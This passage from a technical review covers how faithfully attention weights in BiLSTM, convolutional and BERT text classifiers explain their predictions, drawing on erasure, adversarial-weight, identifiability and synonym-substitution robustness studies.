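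A model's accuracy is a poor guide to how often its decision flips. On Amazon, the flat convolutional model is only 2.2 points less accurate than the recurrent one, but its decision flips three times as often when the product is used to choose which position to remove. Serrano and Smith point out that a question about sport may signal its topic in several sentences, but such repetition can't explain the gap, because all the models classify the same texts.

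### How recurrent encoders spread the signal

Serrano and Smith suggest that a recurrent encoder spreads the signal from a few informative words over many positions. A similar effect was already known in machine translation, where recurrent encoders can shift a word's information to a neighbouring position, so that attention appears to align the wrong words. The late flips fit Serrano and Smith's explanation, but they don't measure the spread directly.

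Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, came closer to measuring it. For each vector h_j, they computed how strongly its length responds to a small change in each word embedding. They then took the entropy of these influences, scaled so that 0 means only one word matters and 1 means all words matter equally. BiLSTM classifiers with ordinary softmax attention averaged 0.71 on IMDB, 0.75 on newsgroup posts and 0.93 on single-sentence reviews. In a 185-word review, 0.71 is equivalent to about 41 words having equal influence and the rest having none. In a 20-word sentence, 0.93 is equivalent to about 16 words. The vector at "superb" therefore depends on many other words too, though many of the words that affect its length may have no bearing on the label.

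An experiment that changes the amount of spreading gives stronger evidence. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, measured how similar an LSTM's vectors are within a text by their conicity, the average cosine between each vector and the mean of all of them:

conicity = (1/n) Σ cos(h_j, h_mean)

Identical vectors have a conicity of 1. On IMDB, the LSTM's vectors had a conicity of 0.69, compared with 0.08 for vectors pointing in random directions. Mohankumar and colleagues then trained a second LSTM with a penalty on conicity, which lowered it to 0.08. Accuracy fell only from 89.5 to 88.5 per cent on IMDB and from 95.6 to 95.4 per cent on Yelp.

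With the penalty, labels flipped after far fewer erasures. An LSTM can therefore classify about as well without the duplication, but it loses most of its resistance to erasure. On Yelp, the penalty also cut the share of attention given to punctuation marks, which make up 11 per cent of the tokens, from 28.6 to 3.1 per cent. A full stop carries little information about a restaurant, but its position can hold a summary of the text as well as any other. The experiment does not show whether the penalised LSTM is also easier to fool by changing words.

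### Erasing a position and deleting a word

An invented example shows why that is a separate question. A text has ten tokens with equal attention weights. One token has a polarity score of +10 and the other nine have −0.5 each, so the output is +0.55 and the label is positive.

Without an encoder, erasing the strong position leaves nine scores of −0.5, and the label flips. If an encoder makes each position's score 20 per cent its own and 80 per cent the average of the whole text, the strong position has a score of +2.44 and each of the others has 0.2 × (−0.5) + 0.8 × 0.55 = +0.34. The output is still +0.55, but erasing the strong position now lowers it only to +0.34, so the label stays the same. Erasing more positions cannot flip the label, because every remaining score is positive.

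A convolutional encoder falls in between. If each position averages the scores of five neighbouring tokens, and the strong token is near the middle, five positions score +1.6 and five score −0.5. Erasing positions from the highest score down flips the label at the fourth erasure.

| Encoder | Original output | Output after erasing the strong position | Erasures needed to flip the label | Output after deleting the strong word from the text |
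|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.55 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Average of five neighbours | +0.55 | +0.43 | 4 | −0.5 |
| 20% own score, 80% whole text | +0.55 | +0.34 | no number is enough while any position remains | −0.5 |

Deleting the word from the text flips the decisions of all three classifiers, because the encoder runs again without the word's +10 to spread. Replacing the word with a synonym whose polarity is +4 also flips them, giving each an output of −0.05. All three depend on the word to the same degree, but erasure at the attention layer detects this only where the word's contribution has stayed at its own position.

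Real classifiers aren't this simple, but Chrysostomou and Aletras's deletion tests on five data sets with two forms of attention suggest the same conclusion. They ranked words by the product of attention and gradient and, separately, by integrated gradients. The second method adds up the gradients with respect to the word embeddings as the embeddings go from zero to their actual values, so it scores the input words rather than the positions after the encoder. The table gives the percentage of tokens deleted before the label flipped. The first two columns are averages over all data sets and both forms of attention, and the last is for IMDB with additive attention.

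| Encoder | Product order | Integrated gradients | Integrated gradients, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each position separately | 17 | 22 | 5 |
| Convolutional | 27 | 26 | 7 |
| LSTM | 44 | 33 | 7 |
| BERT | 52 | 55 | 43 |

When attention weights help choose which words to delete, the LSTM seems to withstand far more deletion than the model that keeps positions separate. Ranking the words directly cuts the average gap between the two models from 27 points to 11, and to only 2 on IMDB. The LSTM does depend on a small set of words in film reviews, but the attention layer is a poor guide to which ones, because a large weight at a position may not reflect the word there.

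BERT kept its label much longer, but its 43 per cent on IMDB is again only an upper limit. When Chrysostomou and Aletras ranked words by how much leaving each one out lowered the probability, its label flipped after 23 per cent.

### Why Amazon reviews flip so easily

In a footnote, Serrano and Smith offer an explanation for the Amazon result. Without an encoder, the embeddings must encode the decision by themselves, and Amazon has more than twice as many documents per distinct word as any of the other data sets. Each embedding must therefore work for many reviews with different ratings, which makes the lack of an encoder a bigger handicap.

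The claim about the embeddings follows from the architecture, but the claim about documents per word is a guess, which they call likely and do not test. It fits some of the figures. Removing the encoder reduces a flat model's accuracy most on Amazon, where single-position flips also increase most, from 11.4 to 39.7 per cent when the product is used to choose the position.

IMDB fits less well. It has less than half as many documents per distinct word as Amazon, yet erasing the word with the largest attention weight flips the decision on slightly more of its reviews (27.9 per cent), even though they average 395 words against Amazon's 73. More documents per word could even help, since each word's score would then be based on more occurrences.

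Other differences between the data sets could also explain the result. Amazon reviews are the shortest, so a single word tends to have a larger share of the average. The labels also differ in how clearly single words indicate them. Serrano and Smith note that "basketball" identifies a topic more clearly than "love" separates a rating of 8 from a rating of 9. They also failed to match the accuracy that Yang and colleagues had reported for Amazon, and suspect that they had not pretrained the embeddings for long enough. Poor embeddings would do the most damage to the model without an encoder, because it has no other representation of the words.

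One could test this directly by training flat models on random samples of 3 million, 1 million, 300,000 and 100,000 Amazon reviews, keeping the vocabulary, pretrained embeddings and test reviews the same so that only the number of documents per word varies. If the footnote is right, the model without an encoder should flip less often as the sample shrinks, and the recurrent model's flip rate should change much less.

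The comparison would need to match test texts by the winning label's lead over the runner-up, because smaller samples also change how confident a model is, and a narrow lead is easy to overturn. Each model would also need several training runs. Serrano and Smith have only one model for each combination, so the variation between runs is unknown.

### Erased inputs are unlike training data

All these tests give the classifier something it never received in training, so the result is equally ambiguous whether the label changes or stays the same. A change may reflect the loss of evidence or only a reaction to the unusual input, as Bastings and Filippova warned.

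Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, showed that a model can keep its prediction after a text has lost the words that justify it. They repeatedly removed the least important word from a text for as long as the prediction stayed the same. In one task, the model decided whether a second sentence followed from a first, contradicted it or did neither. They could shorten the second sentence to 1.5 words on average. "Two man is dancing on the street" became "dancing", and the model still answered "contradiction", though its probability fell from 0.98 to 0.71. People could no longer do the task with the shortened sentences. For pairs where the second sentence did follow from the first, their accuracy fell from 76 to 28 per cent. A recurrent classifier that keeps its label with 95 per cent of its positions erased might also have lost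 the grounds for its answer.

Models also differ in how they react to damaged texts. In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) replaced words with an "unknown" token, starting with the most important, in texts given to BERT and to RoBERTa, a variant of BERT with a revised training procedure. On Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, the two models had similar F1 scores, 90.3 and 90.7. But BERT kept its original label on only 9 per cent of the comments however many words were replaced, while RoBERTa did so on 86 per cent. The internal vectors of masked texts also moved away from those of ordinary texts, by different amounts in the two models.

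In the phrase "The beautiful images and solemn words", masking the three most important words lowered the probability of "positive" from 99 to 72 per cent. Masking two more raised it to 95. Crothers and colleagues conclude that such tests can compare explanations of one model but are unsafe for comparing different models. Serrano and Smith compare different models when they compare encoders. Crothers and colleagues add that masking can amount to an attack. About 91 per cent of the comments were harmless, and a harmless comment does not become toxic when it loses words, so a model is right to keep its label in those cases.

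Erasure at the attention layer avoids part of this problem. The encoder processes the original text, and the output layer receives a weighted average of vectors from that text. Rescaling the remaining attention weights also keeps this average from shrinking towards zero, where any constants that the output layer adds to the label scores would decide the label. Without such constants, rescaling multiplies all the scores by the same positive number, which changes the probabilities but not which label scores highest.

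During training, positions with large attention weights dominated the average passed to the output layer. When those positions are removed, the average differs from those the output layer was trained on, even after the remaining weights are rescaled, because it consists of vectors that almost always contributed little during training.

Erasing words can also make the averaged vector too long. If all the vectors in a text have the same length and weight, their average has that length multiplied by the conicity. On IMDB, the last vector left would be about 1.4 times as long as the full average in the ordinary LSTM, and about 12 times as long in the LSTM trained for low conicity. Erasure therefore produces more unusual inputs for a classifier whose positions differ than for one whose positions are nearly identical, which biases the comparison between encoders. This bias is unlikely to explain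 the whole difference between encoders, because they already differ when a single word out of hundreds is erased, which barely changes the average unless that word had a large weight.

Training the classifier on reduced texts would make such texts familiar to it. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) did this with BERT in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They added to each training batch a copy of every text with most of its tokens removed at random and the label unchanged. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by only 0.7 points on average over six data sets, while accuracy on reduced texts rose by up to 22.9 points.

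They also compared five ways of removing tokens from models without this training. Blocking attention to a token and replacing it with BERT's mask token did the least damage. The blocking applies in every layer of the transformer, so no other position ever receives information from the token. This makes it closer to deleting the word than Serrano and Smith's erasure is, despite the similar name.

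The extra training greatly changed the measured importance of words. On a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, Hase and colleagues searched at random for the words whose removal most reduced the model's confidence. Removing them lowered confidence by 55.8 percentage points in ordinary models and 31.6 in the retrained ones. Some of the original drop probably occurred because the reduced texts were strange. But the retraining also taught the models to give the original label when most of the evidence was missing, which would shrink the drop even if the texts' strangeness had no effect.

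Feng and colleagues trained their models to do the opposite, rewarding them for being uncertain about reduced texts. Accuracy on the sentence-pair task stayed at 85.7 per cent, and the shortest reduced texts that kept their label grew from 1.5 to 2.2 words. Both methods make reduced texts familiar to a classifier, but the earlier one encourages it to keep its label, while Feng's encourages it to be less confident. If applied to Serrano and Smith's models, the two methods could have opposite effects on how much must be removed before labels flip.

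## Different attention weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights instead of erasing positions from the attention layer. They reasoned that if the words with large weights explain a prediction, those words should also matter by other measures of importance, and very different weights should produce a different output. In BiLSTM classifiers, neither was reliably true.

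### Attention compared with other measures of importance

For each word, Jain and Wallace computed a gradient, which is how fast the output changes when the word's input changes slightly and the attention weights stay fixed. They also measured each word's leave-one-out importance, which is how much the output changes when the word is deleted. They compared the ranking of words by attention weight with the ranking by each measure, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The table shows the average τ, given as a range where it differs between a data set's two labels.

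| Data set | Gradient, BiLSTM | Gradient, averaging encoder | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| IMDB | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Tweets about drug reactions | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.29–0.40 |
| Hockey or baseball | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| World or business news | 0.35–0.42 | 0.75–0.77 | 0.32–0.35 |
| Diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
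| Type of anaemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 | 0.42–0.44 |

The averaging encoder processes each word separately, and its attention agreed with the gradients far better than the BiLSTM's did. In the BiLSTM, gradients and leave-one-out importance agreed with each other more closely than attention agreed with either, by more than 0.2 on average.

Kendall's τ may understate the agreement, because it counts every pair of words equally, and in a 179-word review most pairs consist of two words that hardly matter. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this, but reply that such noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out importance. Mohankumar and colleagues used Pearson's correlation, which gives large values more influence. For their LSTM, attention and gradients correlated at 0.80 on IMDB and 0.72 on the hockey and baseball posts, but only 0.43 on Amazon reviews. Their networks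 also differed from Jain and Wallace's, so the two papers' figures aren't directly comparable, but the two higher correlations suggest that attention and gradients often give the most weight to the same few words.

### Shuffled and adversarial weights

Jain and Wallace tested whether attention weights affect the output by shuffling each text's weights among its words 100 times, without rerunning the encoder. For many texts the output hardly changed, even when one word originally had a large weight.

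"Attention is not Explanation" searched each text for the weights that differed most from the original ones while keeping the predicted probability within 0.01 of the original. The difference was measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights with no overlap. For a large share of texts, the divergence came close to this maximum. One negative film review contained the phrase "what a waste of time", and the BiLSTM gave "waste" a large weight. The search found weights that favoured "was" instead, and both sets gave a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. Shuffling this review's weights changed the probability by a median of only 0.006.

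Discharge summaries with the diabetes code were an exception. Changing their attention weights often changed the prediction, probably because it depends on a few words that are near-certain evidence of diabetes.

### Why the output barely changes

The formula for the output score explains how this can happen. If the attention weights change from α to α′ while the encoder's vectors stay the same, the score changes by

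s′ − s = Σ (α′_j − α_j) s_j

Both sets of weights sum to 1, so whatever some tokens gain, others lose. The total amount that moves is the total variation distance, TV = ½ Σ |α′_j − α_j|, which is 0 for identical weights and 1 for weights with no overlap. Moving one unit of weight between two tokens changes the score by the difference between their polarity scores, which can't exceed the gap between the highest and lowest polarity scores in the text. Therefore

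|s′ − s| ≤ (s_max − s_min) × TV

In "dull plot, superb acting", the polarity scores range from −3 for "dull" to +4 for "superb". Shifting a tenth of the attention weight from "superb" to "dull" lowers the overall score by 0.7, the largest change a shift of that size can make. If an encoder has instead given every position a polarity score between +0.3 and +0.5, even completely different weights change the overall score by at most 0.2.

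Confident predictions are also easier to preserve, because the probability changes slowly with the score near 0 and 1. At a probability of 0.5, a tolerance of 0.01 lets the score move by only 0.04 in either direction. At a probability of 0.01, as in the "waste" review, the same tolerance lets the score rise by 0.7 or fall by any amount.

Different weights can also give the same output when the word vectors differ, because the weighted scores can add up to the same total. Without an encoder, the four-word review scored +0.44 with weights of 0.44 on "dull" and "superb" and 0.06 on the other two words. Putting 0.11 on "superb" and 0.89 on "plot" also gives +0.44, although the total variation distance between the two sets of weights is 0.83. An adversarial search can therefore find very different weights that give the same output even when the word embeddings carry the label. An output that stays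 the same when the weights are randomly shuffled is better evidence that the words have similar polarity scores, because shuffling rarely preserves the total when the scores differ. For example, swapping the original weights of "plot" and "superb" lowers the score to −1.08.

Mohankumar and colleagues found that conicity, their measure of how similar a text's vectors are, averaged 0.43 to 0.77 for LSTMs, depending on the data set. They lowered it with the training penalty and, separately, with a modified LSTM that removes from each new vector its component along the mean of the earlier ones. After either change, shuffling the attention weights altered the output much more. With the penalty, the correlation between attention and gradients rose from 0.43 to 0.77 on Amazon and from 0.55 to 0.79 on Yelp. Annotators judged that the penalised LSTM's highlights explained the prediction better than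 the ordinary LSTM's in 72 per cent of sampled Yelp reviews. The modified LSTM lost more accuracy on some tasks, such as diabetes, where it fell from 92.3 to 87.1 per cent.

Conicity is only a rough guide to the bound, because the bound depends on how much the vectors differ along the output weights W. The tweets and the hockey and baseball posts both had a conicity of 0.77, but in Jain and Wallace's BiLSTM, the agreement between attention and gradients was about 0.45 on the tweets and only about 0.1 on the posts. Conicity therefore doesn't fully explain when attention is informative.

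### Weights from a trained attention layer

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the adversarial search. In a working classifier, one attention layer with fixed parameters computes the weights for every text. Jain and Wallace bypassed that layer and chose new weights for each text separately, which left them much freedom because 179 weights had to produce only a single number. They had conceded that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce such weights.

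Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the tasks needed attention at all, by training BiLSTMs with equal weights on every position. They also trained adversarial classifiers to copy the original model's output probabilities while moving the attention weights away from its own. The loss for each text was

TVD(output, original output) − λ KL(weights, original weights)

TVD is the total variation distance between the two outputs. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new weights are from the original ones, and a larger λ rewards moving them further. A single set of parameters now had to work for all texts. The table gives F1 scores, and its last column shows how far the adversarial weights moved, on the scale that ends at 0.69.

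| Data set | Learned weights | Equal weights | Adversarially trained weights | Divergence from the original weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.775 | 0.41 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.942 | 0.48 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.906 | 0.41 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.51 |
| World or business news | 0.964 | 0.960 | – | – |
| Hockey or baseball | 0.942 | 0.934 | – | – |

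Attention improved scores by less than one point on the two news tasks, so Wiegreffe and Pinter excluded them from the other tests, writing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it." Jain and Wallace's lowest correlations came from one of these tasks, classifying hockey and baseball posts.

The trained adversaries partly support Jain and Wallace. On IMDB, another setting of λ raised the divergence to 0.615 with an F1 of 0.905, so a classifier can perform just as well with nearly opposite attention weights. On diabetes, raising the divergence to 0.646 lowered F1 to 0.690, below the result for equal weights. Anaemia showed a similar but smaller drop. Equal weights also hurt performance most on these two tasks, so attention seems hardest to manipulate where the classifier depends on it most. However, the adversary's encoder also differs from the original's, so this experiment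 compares two models with similar outputs and does not measure how much the original model relied on its attention weights.

Attention weights can differ between models even without an adversary. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight ordinary models from different random starting values. The models' attention weights were fairly consistent on SST but varied widely on summaries without the diabetes code. This makes the large divergences that Jain and Wallace found for those summaries less surprising. But it is also a problem for reading the highlights as the reason for a prediction, because ordinary training can produce different highlights for the same text.

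### Informative words and informative positions

Wiegreffe and Pinter's remaining test uses attention weights from one model to guide another. The second model processes each word separately, and its attention weights come from outside. These are its F1 scores:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Type of anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
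| Learned by the second model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Ordinary BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarially trained BiLSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The second model did better with the ordinary BiLSTM's weights than with weights it learned by itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that trained attention reflects some word importance that doesn't depend on the particular model. The second model did poorly with the adversary's weights on every task except anaemia. On diabetes this is partly because the adversary performed badly at the setting Wiegreffe and Pinter used, but on IMDB the adversary had an F1 of 0.905, while the second model reached only 0.700 with the adversary's weights.

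The encoder probably explains that gap. The adversary can attend to an uninformative word because its encoder has copied information about the label there, while the second model receives only the word. The test therefore shows that ordinary attention tends to give more weight to words that indicate the label, but not that the BiLSTM relied on those particular words. The BiLSTM's attention weights may also carry some of the context it has processed.

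Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, studied positions instead of words. They grouped positions by attention rank, clustered their vectors, and estimated how much knowing a vector's cluster reduces uncertainty about the model's output. With a BiLSTM and additive attention, higher-ranked positions held more information about the output, except where the attention weights were nearly equal. This remained true under adversarial manipulation of the weights. A position with high attention can thus hold a lot of information about the label even when the word there contributed little of it.

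Both sides agree that other attention weights can support the same prediction, and that a heat map is not the only possible account of it. They disagree mainly about what an explanation has to do. Jain and Wallace want it to identify the words responsible for the output, while Wiegreffe and Pinter accept a plausible account that need not be unique, and they also caution anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation". Jain and Wallace have stronger evidence on the narrower question of which words a BiLSTM's decision came from, because attention weights do not separate a word's own contribution from what the encoder has added.

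Bastings and Filippova argue that developers who want to know which input words mattered should use methods that trace the output all the way back to the word embeddings. They also describe work by Pruthi and colleagues, who trained models to give little attention to chosen words while still relying on them.

Methods that trace the output back to the words can be unstable too. Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, fine-tuned pairs of transformer classifiers that differed only in the random starting values of their output layers. For texts that both models labelled the same way, they compared the top quarter of words in each model's explanation. With integrated gradients, the two lists shared on average only 56 per cent of their combined distinct words. The overlap with a model whose output layers had been reset to random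 values was nearly as high, at 50 per cent. They did not test attention, but their results show that using gradients instead does not guarantee a stable explanation.

### Attention weights in transformers

*On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) explains why different attention weights can give exactly the same output from a transformer head. A head's output is A T, where each row of A holds one position's attention weights and T holds the vectors that the head averages. If the text has more tokens than those vectors have independent dimensions, some changes to A leave A T the same. In the standard version of BERT, each head works in 64 dimensions, so for a 200-token text there are at least 135 independent ways to shift weight without changing the head's output.

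*On Identifiability in Transformers* subtracts the part of the weights that has no effect and calls the remainder effective attention. Effective weights can be negative, so they are no longer shares of a total. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) offers a corrected version that is again a probability distribution. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) counts alternative weights only if the head could have computed them, a condition much like Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection.

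Models with similar attention can also respond differently to their inputs. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compared several language models and found that their average attention to the input tokens was closely correlated, with r² (the squared correlation) between 0.75 and 0.98. The effects of removing parts of the input were much less similar across models. Attention rollout, another way to summarize attention, multiplies the layers' attention tables together to follow information through the network. It was almost uncorrelated with average attention, with r² no higher than 0.054. Yet *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists rollout as one of two standard ways to explain transformers. The other, relevance propagation, distributes the output score backwards through the attention layers and the small networks between them.

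Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, studied language models that predict the next word. They added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in every head, which raised the attention on those tokens by 16 to 24 per cent. Predictions from GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter LLaMA model did not improve or worsen measurably, while a three-billion-parameter LLaMA showed some early signs of harm. Replacing such words in the text did affect predictions, so Dangal and Shakya conclude that the words matter because of the content of their vectors, not the amount of attention they receive. However, they confirmed the increase in attention only between tokens five positions apart, while the lack of effect was found at distances of 40 to 90.

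*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) trains a small network to predict which words people would mark as justifying a label. The network's only input is the attention weights to and from the classification token in BERT's last layer. It matched the marked words better than thirteen other methods, even on a task absent from its training. On single-sentence film reviews, its F1 was 0.398, against 0.350 for the best alternative. This is evidence that its explanations are plausible to people, because the network learned from human judgements rather than from what changes BERT's output.

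### Editing the text to change the explanation

Editing a text can also change the explanation for a classifier's label without changing the label. *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2022) introduces TextExplanationFooler, a program that searches for word substitutions that do this. It first blanks out each word to measure how much the explanation changes, then starts with the words that change it most. For each word, it tries 15 near-synonyms of the same part of speech, discards those that change the label, and keeps the one that moves the explanation furthest from the original.

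Ivankay and colleagues tested six kinds of classifier on five data sets, with explanations from gradients, integrated gradients and attention. Deliberately chosen word substitutions changed all the explanations far more than random ones did. In a news item about an American air base in Romania, three replacements lowered the correlation between the old and new importance scores to −0.07, while the probability of the label "World" fell only from 0.99 to 0.97. One replaced "Rumsfeld" with "Clinton", which changes who the story is about.

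A follow-up by Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022), *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, therefore divides the change in the explanation by the size of the change in the text. It also takes replacement words from a context-aware language model. For the sentence "press the delete key", the original program produced "newspaper the delete key", and the importance scores before and after the change still correlated at 0.6. The newer one produced "hit the delete key", which reads naturally and lowered the correlation to −0.05.

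Ivankay and colleagues attacked each of BERT's 144 attention heads separately, changing at most a fifth of the words. Attention weights generally changed more in later layers than in earlier ones, while heads in the same layer were about equally robust. They leave the cause open, but a likely one is that information spreads between positions as it moves through the network. In the first layer, only the edited positions have different input vectors. By the later layers, the other positions have taken in information from the edited words, so the attention scores between unedited words can change too. This is a problem for explanations that use only the last layer. Even so, transformer attention as a whole seemed more robust than the other explanations they tested.

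Ivankay and colleagues treat these changes as evidence against faithfulness because they assume that similar texts with the same label should have similar explanations. But an edit may change which words the model uses, and a faithful explanation should then change too. Attention can also change while the evidence for the label stays the same. Suppose we replace "plot" in "dull plot, superb acting" with "storyline", which also has a polarity score of 0 but an attention score of 2. Without an encoder, "storyline" gets a weight of 0.32, compared with 0.06 for "plot", and the correlation between the old and new weights is only 0.58. The output is still positive, at +0.32, and "superb" and "dull" still account for all of it.

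## Replacing words with synonyms

Synonym substitution is a common robustness test in which a program searches for near-synonym replacements that make the classifier err. Researchers then report accuracy under attack, the share of test texts the classifier still labels correctly after the search. They may also report the success rate, the share of originally correct decisions that the attack flips. If an attack lowers accuracy from 90 to 9 per cent, its success rate is 90 per cent.

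### How the search works

The program first ranks the words by their influence on the output, for example by deleting each one and recording how far the probability of the correct label falls. Starting with the most influential word, it looks up possible replacements and discards those that fail a similarity check. If a remaining replacement changes the predicted label, the search stops. Otherwise, the program keeps the replacement that lowers the probability most and moves on to the next word. The attack fails if the program runs out of words.

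The best-known program of this kind is TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* It needs only the classifier's output probabilities. It leaves very common words such as "the" unchanged. For each other word it tries to replace, it takes up to 50 candidate replacements from a set of word vectors adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart. Each candidate must be the same part of speech as the original word. TextFooler also checks each edit with a sentence encoder, a network that turns a sentence into a single vector, and rejects candidates that move this vector too far.

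One negative review described characters in "impossibly contrived situations" who were "totally estranged from reality". TextFooler changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", and an LSTM classifier then labelled the review positive.

Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 test texts from each of five data sets. The table shows percentage accuracy before and after the attack, with the average percentage of words changed in brackets.

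| Data set (average length in words) | Convolutional | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence film reviews (20) | 78.0 → 2.8 (14.3) | 80.7 → 3.1 (14.9) | 86.0 → 11.5 (16.7) |
| IMDB (215) | 89.2 → 0.0 (3.5) | 89.8 → 0.3 (5.1) | 90.9 → 13.6 (6.1) |
| Yelp (152) | 93.8 → 1.1 (8.3) | 96.0 → 2.1 (10.6) | 97.0 → 6.6 (13.9) |
| News topics (43) | 91.5 → 1.5 (15.2) | 91.3 → 3.8 (18.6) | 94.2 → 12.5 (22.0) |
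| Real or fake news (885) | 96.7 → 15.9 (11.0) | 94.0 → 16.4 (10.1) | 97.8 → 19.3 (11.7) |

BERT was the hardest model to fool on every data set, and TextFooler had to change more words to fool it. Even so, BERT's accuracy on the two-label tasks fell far below the 50 per cent that guessing would give. This is possible because TextFooler can make many attempts at each text, and it queried BERT an average of 1,134 times per IMDB review. Accuracy under attack therefore reflects the worst edits that a search can find, and ordinary rewording would lower accuracy much less.

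### Recurrent networks and self-attention

Hsieh, Cheng and colleagues (2019) compared recurrent and self-attentive classifiers in *On the Robustness of Self-Attentive Models*. They trained three classifiers on Yelp reviews: a BiLSTM with an attention layer, a fine-tuned BERT, and a three-layer BERT without pretraining. The third helps separate the effects of architecture and pretraining. They selected 100 texts that all three classifiers labelled correctly and allowed each attack to replace only one word. The table shows the attacks' success rates in per cent.

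| Word replaced | Replacement | BiLSTM | BERT | BERT without pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Any | From a list of synonyms | 27 | 6 | 15 |
| Largest attention weight | Any word that flips the label | 62 | 17 | 35 |
| Most influential | Any word that flips the label | 79 | 52 | 53 |
| Most influential | As above, but keeping the sentence vector close | 78 | 50 | 53 |

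The BiLSTM's decisions flipped most often under each of these attacks. When the attack instead replaced the word that had the smallest attention weight, BERT without pretraining flipped most often, on 32 per cent of decisions, compared with 16 per cent for the BiLSTM and 11 per cent for BERT. Pretraining made little difference when the attack chose the most influential word, so the architecture seems to account for most of the gap between BERT and the BiLSTM in that case. When the attack chose the word that had the largest attention weight, pretraining halved the success rate.

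Only the synonym-list attack resembles TextFooler. The others could substitute almost any word, and even the one with the sentence constraint turned "enjoyed my visit" into "enjoyed cello visit". People who read the texts from this last attack gave the original label to 68.8 per cent of those targeting BERT and only 52.1 per cent of those targeting the BiLSTM. The second figure is close to chance, so some of the BiLSTM's extra flips were probably reactions to texts that no longer had a clear sentiment.

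The gap was also smaller on another task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Synonyms from the list flipped 63 per cent of the BiLSTM's decisions and 56 per cent of BERT's.

Hsieh and colleagues also give a theoretical argument. In a self-attention head, the attention score that position i gives to position j is

a_ij = e_i · (A e_j)

where A combines two learned matrices. Suppose a replacement changes the embedding at position j by Δ. For any other position i, only one of its scores changes, and the change is e_i · (A Δ). The vector A Δ is the same for every i. If the embeddings point in many different directions, most are nearly perpendicular to A Δ, so most of these scores hardly change. For embeddings spread evenly over the unit sphere in d dimensions, the theorem gives

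average |change in a_ij| ≤ C δ / √d

where δ is the greatest length Δ can have and C is the product of the two matrices' norms, which measure how much each can stretch a vector. With C = δ = 1 and BERT's 768 dimensions, the average change is at most 0.036. In a recurrent network, by contrast, each state depends on the previous one, so changing a word alters every later state.

This argument covers only part of a replacement's effect, because the new word's vector also enters the head's weighted average at every position. The theorem describes an average over random embeddings, while an attacker looks for the worst replacement. The comparison with recurrent networks is uneven because it bounds the changes in self-attention but shows only that recurrent states change, not by how much.

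Hsieh and colleagues therefore measured directly how much a one-word attack changed the vectors. The difference between the old and new vectors averaged 0.83 of the original vectors' length in the BiLSTM and 0.56 in BERT. In an example they plotted, the change in BERT affected few positions after the first layer but gradually spread to the whole text in later ones, so a theorem about one layer explains little about the output of the twelfth.

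### Later attacks

BERT's advantage mostly persisted in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, where Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) tested a program called GAversary. It maintains a population of edited versions of the text rather than going through the words in a fixed order. It combines the most promising versions, adds further replacements and repeats the process. They compared it with two older attacks. BAE uses BERT to propose words that fit the context, and A2T ranks words by gradients. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

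| Data set | Attack | Convolutional | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence film reviews | None | 76.8 | 77.9 | 84.2 |
| | BAE | 27.6 | 25.0 | 36.5 |
| | A2T | 44.3 | 38.6 | 59.8 |
| | GAversary | 5.8 | 7.0 | 19.5 |
| News topics | None | 91.6 | 91.6 | 95.1 |
| | BAE | 73.9 | 73.5 | 81.6 |
| | A2T | 82.2 | 77.5 | 82.9 |
| | GAversary | 56.9 | 62.1 | 73.2 |

BERT has the highest accuracy in every row, though it also started higher. The share of originally correct decisions that flipped is a fairer comparison, and BERT's is the lowest in five of the six attacks. The exception is A2T on news, which flipped about 13 per cent of BERT's correct decisions and 10 per cent of the convolutional model's.

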